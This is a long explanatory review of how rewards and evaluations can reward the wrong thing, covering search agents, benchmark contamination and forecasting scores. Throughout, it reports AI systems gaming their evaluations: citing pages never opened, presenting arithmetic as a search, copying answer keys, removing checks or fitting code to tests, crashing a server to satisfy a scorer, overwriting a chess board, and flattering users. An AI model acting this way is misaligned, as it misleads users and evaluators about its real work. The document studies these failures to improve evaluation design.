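Search engines and chatbots now also write answers that cite a handful of pages, so being featured in them is a new goal for page owners. Aggarwal and colleagues tested ways to achieve this in *GEO* (generative engine optimisation, 2024). Adding quotations, statistics and references to a page raised its visibility in AI answers by up to 40 percent, while the older tactic of repeating keywords had little effect. The researchers measured how prominently the answers used a page, but not whether the additions were true.

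How much such pages distort AI answers in practice is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found such claims in only 5 percent of answers and references to Pravda in 8 percent, mostly on subjects that few reliable sites had covered. If they are right that sparse coverage is the cause, the easiest way to get a claim into AI answers is to write about such subjects.

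### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

A *search agent* is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, opens some of the results and then answers. Commercial "deep research" systems repeat this many times and write a report with citations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists the rewards used to train such agents. The simplest, exact match, is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Another, F1, gives partial credit for shared words, so "Curie" scores 0.67 against "Marie Curie". Developers can also use a judge model to check whether the answer agrees with the reference.

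These rewards need questions with short, definite answers. Developers often write such questions by stringing facts together. A question might describe a film without naming it and ask where its director was born. The agent should identify the film, find out who directed it and look up the director's birthplace, but the evaluator checks only the name of the town. An agent gets full marks whether it follows all three steps, guesses the town from a single clue, or recalls the town from its earlier training and cites a page it never opened. Guessing and recalling take less work than searching, and the reward reinforces them just as strongly.

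Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tried to reward the missing steps. They had a language model split each training question into single facts, such as "person A directed film B". An agent gets credit for a fact only if its final response names everyone and everything involved, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the answer. Without the chain, an agent could earn credit for true facts about the wrong film. To get an evidence score E, the researchers take the share of facts that pass and divide it by the best share among a group of attempts at the same question. The reward is

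0.7 + 0.3 × E for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

They trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters this way, and rewarded others only for right answers. Each attempt in training could use up to 64,000 tokens, and at that limit both methods improved on the starting models on all four test benchmarks. When the researchers doubled the limit for testing, models of both sizes trained with the evidence reward still beat their starting models on every benchmark, but those rewarded only for right answers did worse than their starting models on two of the four. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, the larger model scored 20.5 percent before training, 18.9 percent after training on right answers alone, and 24.8 percent after training with the evidence reward. A likely reason for the decline is that rewarding only the answer teaches an agent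 to take shortcuts, which help when the token limit is low but keep it from making good use of a higher one.

The evidence reward has gaps too. A right answer with no evidence still earns 0.7. Because E is relative, an attempt that supports only two of eight facts gets full marks for evidence if no other attempt in its group did better. The judge compares each fact with all the cited text together, including the snippets on search result pages, so an agent doesn't have to open a page or attach a citation to the right sentence. Citing more pages rarely lowers the reward, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited addresses.

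*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls padding an answer with citations "citation hacking". Its reward scores how well the citations cover the claims. An agent could maximise that score by citing every document it retrieved, so a judge model also penalises irrelevant citations. Coverage has a weight of 3 and the outcome a weight of 2, so training depends heavily on that judge. The reward also has a separate value for declining to answer. When a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, an agent that has found nothing loses nothing by guessing. If abstaining earned 0.3, guessing would raise the expected reward only for an agent with more than a 30 percent chance of being right.

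Audits of finished systems show how often citations fail. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across the systems tested, and that many statements were not supported by the system's own listed sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to pages on the right topic can hide factual failures, so a reward for working, relevant links would miss those failures. These audits do not show that training caused the bad citations, since a model may misread a source.

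### Searching for the sake of it

A reward for right answers also doesn't depend on whether the agent needed to search. Some developers reward searching directly. The survey of agentic search describes a method called ReZero that gives a bonus for every retry, with each bonus a fixed fraction of the previous one. The bonus depends on the number of retries and on a valid format, regardless of what the retries find. *Deep Research* (2025), another survey, describes a method called IKEA that, by contrast, rewards an agent for answering easy questions from its own knowledge and penalises unnecessary searches. This could encourage unsupported answers if the agent misjudges what it knows.

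A reward for using web tools led to an exploit in one of OpenAI's released models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, where it was more frequent than any other misaligned behaviour OpenAI tracked across several GPT-5 models. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI attributed it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model could earn that reward by entering a sum in the browser without retrieving anything, and presenting this as a search misled users about where the answer came from.

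OpenAI then tried to forecast how common the exploit would be in a later model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used a grader model to count misbehaviour. They predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but measured 35.2 per 100,000 after release. Most of the error seems to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. They also tested the method retrospectively on GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed the exploit before release. The method can therefore find new exploits, but its estimates of how often users will encounter them may be far off.

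### When the answer is on the web

An agent with web access can also find the answers to its own test, because researchers publish many benchmarks online and other people copy them. To measure how often this happens, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI gave three Perplexity search agents questions from three benchmarks, then checked the logs for copies of those benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025).

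| Benchmark | Kind of question | Questions for which an agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard, across many subjects | about 3.4% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.9–4.2% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.0–1.2% |

In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copied dataset and gave that instead. To check that the affected questions were not just easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran those questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15 percent. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, quotes this figure without saying that it covers only the affected questions. A fall of 15 percentage points on 3.4 percent of the questions would lower the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point.

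Half a point can still matter when leading models score within a point or two of each other. The check also missed copies on other sites. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell when the researchers limited search to pages that predated each benchmark. Some later pages may have given answers away, though a date limit also removes legitimate new information. The rates also depend on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

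Medical exam questions leak much more, because revision sites and forums reproduce them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks and checked whether the pages it visited gave away answers. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found such pages for 507 of 2,089 questions and got about 95 percent of those right. Without search, it got 72 percent of the whole set right. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, the leaks added about 5 points to its score.

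The paper's headline figure, inflation of up to 4 percent, is less reliable. It is based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and appears to be the agent's score on all of them (24.8 percent) minus its score on those for which no search returned the address of a known dataset or exam site (20.8 percent). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives a negative number, even though nearly a quarter of the answers leaked. The two groups of questions probably differ in difficulty, so the subtraction does not isolate the effect of the leaks.

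Agents sometimes find an answer online that they would have given anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a team of agents solved 11 BrowseComp questions in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the questions again, 8 of the 11 answers were still right, and the overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking every leaked answer wrong would have lowered the score by nearly four times as much.

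### The US centre's review of its own tests

In late 2025, CAISI reported on a search for cheating in its past evaluations. There were too many logs for people to read, so CAISI used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer received the log, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, then rated its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating that it reported.

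CAISI separates *solution contamination*, where an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

| Benchmark | Intended task | What the models did instead | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by attacking or analysing software | Found the string or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
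| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in real software | Read a later version that contained the fix | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in real software | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench | Attack a server through a named flaw | Produced the required effect without using the flaw | at least five models |

In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o sent a server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was down.

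CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess secret strings on Cybench, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scorer restored the files before grading. Successes were therefore rare partly because the benchmarks were hard to cheat on.

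The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested newer models for cheating and found that every one tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates on cybersecurity tasks from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates cover all kinds of cheating, and searching online for solutions was one of the more common kinds.

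### Is looking it up cheating?

Instructions do not always make clear whether looking up an answer is cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompts had not told models to avoid looking up answers online. CAISI defines cheating by the evaluator's intent because an unintended solution spoils the measurement whatever the model understood. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as actions that fall outside a task's scope or break its explicit rules. Models that cheated by this definition often described their actions as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have genuinely misunderstood.

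There is a good argument that an agent which finds the answer has done its job. People use search tools to learn what others have already worked out, and a doctor who reads the study that settles a question has not cheated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a 78 percent leakage rate for Valyu, a commercial research agent, on PubMedQA. But that benchmark's questions come from the abstracts of medical articles, so finding the right article is arguably the skill a research agent should have.

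The counterargument is that an agent that copied an answer key from Hugging Face will probably do worse on users' questions than on the evaluation, because few of those questions have an answer key there. CAISI's definition of solution contamination provides a workable test, which is whether the source would be available in the situation that the evaluation imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can read the software's documentation but not next year's version of the code. Likewise, in cryptography challenges, CAISI accepts the use of FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers, but not a competitor's published solution.

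By this standard, the same lookup can be acceptable in ordinary use but wrong in an evaluation. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug that the software's maintainers have already fixed, copying their fix may be the best solution. Evaluators therefore have to say which situation a test represents. CAISI's old rules for CVE-Bench limited models to the supplied material, which seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, although human researchers often do so. The new rules allow the source code but forbid looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. CAISI has also taken its coding tests offline and restricted its cybersecurity tests to approved sites to keep agents from finding the answers.

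During training, a lookup can do harm even if it breaks no rule, because the reward depends only on the answer. When agents search the live web to answer a published set of questions, rewarding them for matching the reference answers reinforces searching for the answer key as readily as searching for evidence. If an agent learns to look for the key, that habit doesn't help it with questions that have no answer key.

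## Forecasting: scores that reward something other than a good forecast

Forecasts are unusually easy to check. A chemist may never find out whether a proposed molecule would have worked, but anyone can see whether it rained the day after a forecast, without a learned model or a judge. A score can still reward bad forecasts, because someone has to choose the formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number.

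### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance of rain. One obvious way to score the forecast is by absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. An honest report of 70 percent has an error of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, which averages 0.42 given the forecaster's belief. A report of 100 percent has an error of 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.30. The forecaster therefore expects a better score from claiming to be certain of rain.

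The Brier score, which dates from 1950, squares the distance instead. The honest report now loses 0.21 on average and the report of 100 percent still loses 0.30. For a belief p and a report r, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The report has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) calls a scoring rule *strictly proper* if stating one's true belief always has a better expected score than any other report. There are infinitely many such rules. Another common one is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its penalty for confident mistakes has no upper limit. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 percent, is not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent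 the same score.

This guarantee holds only if the forecaster wants the highest expected score, is scored on every forecast, cannot influence the event, and does not already know the outcome. In practice, forecasting often fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### When only rank counts

Most forecasting contests give prizes for finishing first. Suppose two contestants both believe there is a 70 percent chance of rain, and one reports 70 percent while the other reports 80 percent. The exaggerated report has a worse expected Brier score, 0.22 against 0.21, but it beats the honest one whenever it rains, which is seven times in ten.

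Contestants do exploit this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the US college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled both the games and the entries rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation. Their repair is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two contestants and a score of 1 minus the Brier loss, each one's chance of winning is

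½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score).

Subtracting the rival's score leaves the incentive to be honest intact, because a contestant has no control over it. In the rain example, the honest contestant now wins 50.5 percent of the time. (Dividing each score by the total of all scores would also give valid odds, but the total depends on the outcome. Here it is smaller if the day stays dry, so a point would be worth more in the dry than in the rain, and honesty would no longer pay best.)

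Odds of 50.5 percent are fair to the honest contestant but do little to identify the better forecaster. A second version of the mechanism holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) reports that organisers still mostly give the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score, partly because of a folk belief that having many questions removes the incentive to exaggerate. The paper describes a setting in which that incentive remains even with many questions.

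Developers who rank language models on a benchmark are running a contest too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has to forecast, in September 2024, political and economic events of 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. In the extreme case, the winner determines every answer and the two candidates are equally likely to win. A model that assigns 50 percent to every event then gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that assigns probabilities as if one candidate were certain to win gets either 0, which is a perfect score, or 1. Its expected loss is twice as high, but it has a 50 percent chance of topping the table.

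This can happen without any strategy on the model's part. If developers test many models with different biases, the winner will probably be one whose bias happened to match events, and its score will overstate its skill. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single election can decide the ranking.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

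People tend to ask whether experts predicted a disaster only after it has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk. Suppose a river has a 10 percent chance of flooding each week. When every week is scored, an honest forecast of 10 percent has an average Brier loss of 0.09, while a constant forecast of 100 percent has a loss of 0.90. When only the weeks with floods are scored, the honest forecast has a loss of 0.81 and the constant forecast has a loss of 0.

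Lerch and colleagues compared an ideal forecast, which used all the available information, with an "extremist" forecast that added 2.5 to it every time.

| Observations scored | Mean squared error, ideal forecast | Mean squared error, extremist forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Only those above 1.64 (about the top 5 percent) | 2.12 | 1.61 |

Forecasters can risk more than their reputations. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

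Ignoring the dry weeks is the extreme case of giving one outcome more weight than the other. If a flood week counts w times as much as a dry week, the report with the lowest expected Brier loss is no longer p but

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If the true chance of a flood is 10 percent and the score in flood weeks is multiplied by 9, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 50 percent. The best report approaches 100 percent as the weight grows, so an evaluator who cares more about floods cannot simply multiply the score in flood weeks.

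A score can, however, give extra weight to particular questions instead of particular outcomes. For a quantity such as rainfall, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold: more than 1 millimetre, more than 2, and so on. A weighted version gives more weight to the high thresholds every day, including days without extreme rain, so it still penalises false alarms. Lerch and colleagues recommend such scores for judging forecasts of extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to weather models that issue a single forecast, after using a statistical method to turn each forecast into a set of probabilities.

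### Forecasts that change the outcome

Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event, which is true of the weather but not of a run on a bank. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes a probability r that a bank will fail, and this frightens depositors enough to make the real probability 0.3 + 0.6r. Only a report of 75 percent matches the probability it brings about, and its expected Brier loss is about 0.19. If the forecaster reports 100 percent, the chance of failure rises to 90 percent and the expected loss falls to 0.10. The forecaster gains by making the failure more likely, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. The report of 100 percent is also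 dishonest, since the forecaster believes the probability is 90 percent.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is bounded, a designer can choose a rule under which the best-scoring report is as close as desired to one that equals the probability it brings about. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. These results assume ideal score-maximisers, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often real forecasters, human or artificial, act on it.

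### Why weather models blur storms

Many weather models predict a map instead of a probability, and developers usually train them to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring cells. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one cell has no error if it is right. If it is wrong, it has an error of 1 in the cell where it missed the storm and 1 in the cell where it wrongly predicted one, which meteorologists call the *double penalty*. Its expected error is therefore 1. A forecast of half a storm in each cell has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in either case. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though it shows weather that cannot occur.

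Squared error works as designed here, because it rewards a forecast of the average, which is half a storm in each cell. But someone deciding whether to board up the windows needs to know that a full storm may come, and may see no reason to act on a forecast of half a storm.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring to expect. Let ρ be the correlation between the forecast and the real weather at some spatial scale, and σ the strength of the forecast's variations, with the real strength set to 1. The expected squared error is

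σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variations has an error of 1, exactly the same as a blank map, while one with variations of half the real strength has an error of 0.75. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and everything becomes harder to predict further ahead, so blurring should be worst for fine detail in long forecasts.

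Subich and colleagues, of Canada's environment ministry, found this in GraphCast, a leading AI weather model. As they trained a coarse version, the strength of its temperature variations at a scale of about 400 kilometres closely followed their correlation with the real weather. The full version has a quarter-degree grid, with points under 30 kilometres apart, but its effective resolution, the finest scale at which its forecasts vary about as much as real weather, was 1,250 kilometres. Its forecast of winter storm Eunice three and a half days ahead was too smooth and too weak.

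Their remedy splits the squared error at each scale into a penalty for variations of the wrong strength and a penalty for poor correlation, then changes the second so that weakening the forecast no longer reduces it. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the best strength is now 1. Briefly retraining GraphCast with this loss improved its effective resolution to 160 kilometres and its predictions of the strength of tropical cyclones and extreme surface winds. The retraining took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, whereas training a comparable model from scratch takes about a year. A sharp forecast can still put the storm in the wrong place, and in the two-cell case it will do so half the time.

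The more common remedy is to have the model produce many possible maps. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes the aim as a collection of plausible trajectories whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Some developers train such models with the CRPS, a proper scoring rule, but they usually apply it to each location separately. In the two-cell example, a set where half the maps show storms in both cells and half show none gets the same CRPS as a set where every map has exactly one storm. Each cell has a storm in half of the maps in both sets, and the score doesn't measure the relationship between cells.

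*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained this way capture large patterns but have too little fine-scale variation. It adds a term that applies the CRPS to the strength of variations at each spatial scale. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) similarly combines the two kinds of CRPS. A rule that is proper at each location can therefore still need another term to reward realistic maps.

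### Backtests that leak the future

A language model can forecast elections, wars and rain, but scoring it on new questions means waiting for the answers. Developers therefore use *backtests*, in which the model forecasts past events when given only information from before a chosen date. The score is meaningful only if the model has not been exposed to the outcome some other way.

The choice of questions alone can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might include it because the answer was already known to be no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed by 2025, and a model that knows the test date can work out the answer. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, could be answered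 this way. Questions that a language model writes from old news articles can also reveal their answers, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. On one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers answered more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

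Search is a bigger source of leakage. Many backtests let the model search the web with a date limit, on the assumption that the search engine will return only pages from before that date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and roughly 90 to 100 pages per question.

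| Questions for which at least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the date limit | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Site owners update old pages without changing the date, and old articles carry links to new ones. When the question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a 2016 article with a snippet beside it about a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it shows that there was none by 2024.

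El Lahib and colleagues then gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages that didn't leak the answer, hardly better than saying 50 percent every time, and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked it. They chose questions where a page gave away the answer, so the average effect on a backtest would be smaller.

Filters remove most leaks, but not all. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a filter removed 320 of 341 leaking search results, along with 577 harmless ones, and 1.5 percent of the results it let through still leaked. *OracleProto* (2026) found a similar rate, 1.37 percent of 10,000 results. If leaks fell at random, an agent that read 50 results per question at that rate would see at least one leak on about half of the questions. Even a perfect filter would not change the order of the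 results, which reflects what people now know to be important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently in the results.

The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Testers usually look for this by comparing its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't distinguish remembered outcomes from legitimate knowledge, since a model also knows more about the world close to its cutoff. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which testers would usually have counted as leakage.

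Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to detect memorised outcomes. One is to look for a sudden jump at the training cutoff, where memorised outcomes stop abruptly, whereas legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. Small leaks are worth finding because even a partial memory can greatly improve a score. If an event happens and a model would have given it a 40 percent chance without any leak, its Brier loss is 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, cuts the loss to 0.09, which is three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer.

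Leaked answers do more damage in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for using them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write forecasting questions from news articles and found that more than 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer. Training Qwen3-8B on the unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training it on the same number of questions with the leaks removed made it better. The researchers also replaced web search with a fixed archive of news and used only articles published at least a month before each question resolved.

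### Training language models to forecast

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed. The model saw each question once, in date order, because with repeated passes it learned what had happened instead of how to forecast. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best version had a Brier score of 0.190. The starting model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market's own prices scored 0.151.

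Some versions behaved strangely along the way.

| Version | Forecasts below 10% or above 90% | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, no guards | 39.3% | Many forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 |
| Modified algorithm, no guards | 7.9% | Switches between English and Chinese, gibberish |
| With guards and 100,000 more questions | 13.1% | Less of both |

The guards included a length limit, early stopping, and penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. The gibberish resembles ether0's drift into other scripts, since the Brier score, like ether0's reward, depends only on the final answer.

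The forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are harder to explain, because they make the expected Brier score worse and so are not reward hacking in the usual sense. They come from the standard training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division removes the Brier score's incentive to report the probability the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports 70 percent and the sampled forecasts cluster around that figure. If the event happens, raising the forecast slightly changes the Brier loss at a rate of 0.6, and if it doesn't, at a rate of 1.4. The rewards are therefore more than twice as spread out when the event doesn't happen, and dividing by the spread gives those cases less than half the weight.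 This is the same problem as with the flood weeks. Because cases where the event happens now count 1.4/0.6 times as much as the others, the best report is about 84 percent instead of 70. As the forecasts rise, the imbalance grows and the best report moves closer to 100 percent.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified this bias for yes-or-no outcomes. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while models trained on the same reward with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, stayed well calibrated: events they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between answers. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities too extreme but had no significant effect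 on how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. At least in these experiments, that counts against the suggestion in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that extreme forecasts probably show a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

The fix is to leave out the division, as most recent work does. Ye and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search an archive of dated news and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 41.6 to 50.5 percent, and its Brier score, here summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. To find the source of the gain, they had other models forecast from the articles each version had found. All of these models did slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to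 0.016 points. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports similar progress for gpt-oss-120b, which the forecasting company Mantic trained on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on a Metaculus tournament, where 0 means always saying 50 percent and 100 means perfect foresight, rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models in the comparison.

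Two proper rules can still train different forecasters, because being proper determines only which forecast gets the best expected score, not how quickly the score worsens as forecasts move away from it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b with five proper rules and kept everything else the same. The Brier reward gave the best Brier score, 0.165, and the logarithmic reward gave the best calibration. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50 percent had the worst Brier score of the five, 0.173, though this was still better than the untrained model's 0.186. The main comparison had only one training run per rule, so the small differences may be due to chance. The researchers left out the usual penalty on KL divergence because they reasoned that it would sacrifice forecast quality to keep the model close to its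 starting point.

Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and to give a probability q that its answer was right. The reward was 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The model maximises its expected reward under this rule by reporting its honest confidence, but it has little incentive to make an unlikely guess. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right, reported honestly, earns only 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. These answers were honest but useless, and they kept the model from trying guesses that training could reinforce.

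Chandak and colleagues added 1 point for a right answer, whatever the stated confidence q. The same guess now scored 0.0525 on average, and because the extra point didn't depend on q, stating honest confidence still gave the best expected score. "Unknown" fell to about 4 percent of answers, and accuracy improved. Rewarding accuracy alone made the stated probabilities score worse than a constant confidence of 0.

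*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked outcomes altogether by training on live questions and giving the reward once the event has resolved. The drawback is delay, since a question about next year earns no reward until then. Even without leaks, the outcome is a noisy measure of a single forecast's quality, because a careless guess can turn out right and a careful forecast wrong. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that rewarding outcomes alone may therefore reinforce shortcuts, and describes work that also scores the research behind a forecast against a written list of criteria. These scores arrive sooner and give more detail, but they bring back a grader that persuasive reasoning might fool, a risk that scoring against real outcomes avoids.

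## Language models that reason about how they are graded

A small game-playing network finds exploits by trial and error, so it may never come across a rare one. A language model that can open the file of unit tests, or guess from the wording of a task how a program will check the answer, may work out such an exploit on its first attempt.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes this change in the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. When Palisade Research told models to beat a strong chess program, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy program or overwrote the board with a winning position. Many of the hacks the post lists would have been too difficult for any model before 2024. Reinforcement learning probably contributed too, because it rewards persistence, a willingness to try unlikely solutions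 and perhaps thinking about the evaluation.

### Flattery, length and confidence

Models that learn from human ratings can exploit them without reasoning about how they are graded. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

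Length works in a similar way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward that measured only length, and got most of the improvement that a real reward model had given them. Raters also tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty, and Zhou and colleagues (2024) identified this in *Relying on the Unreliable* as one source of models' overconfident tone.

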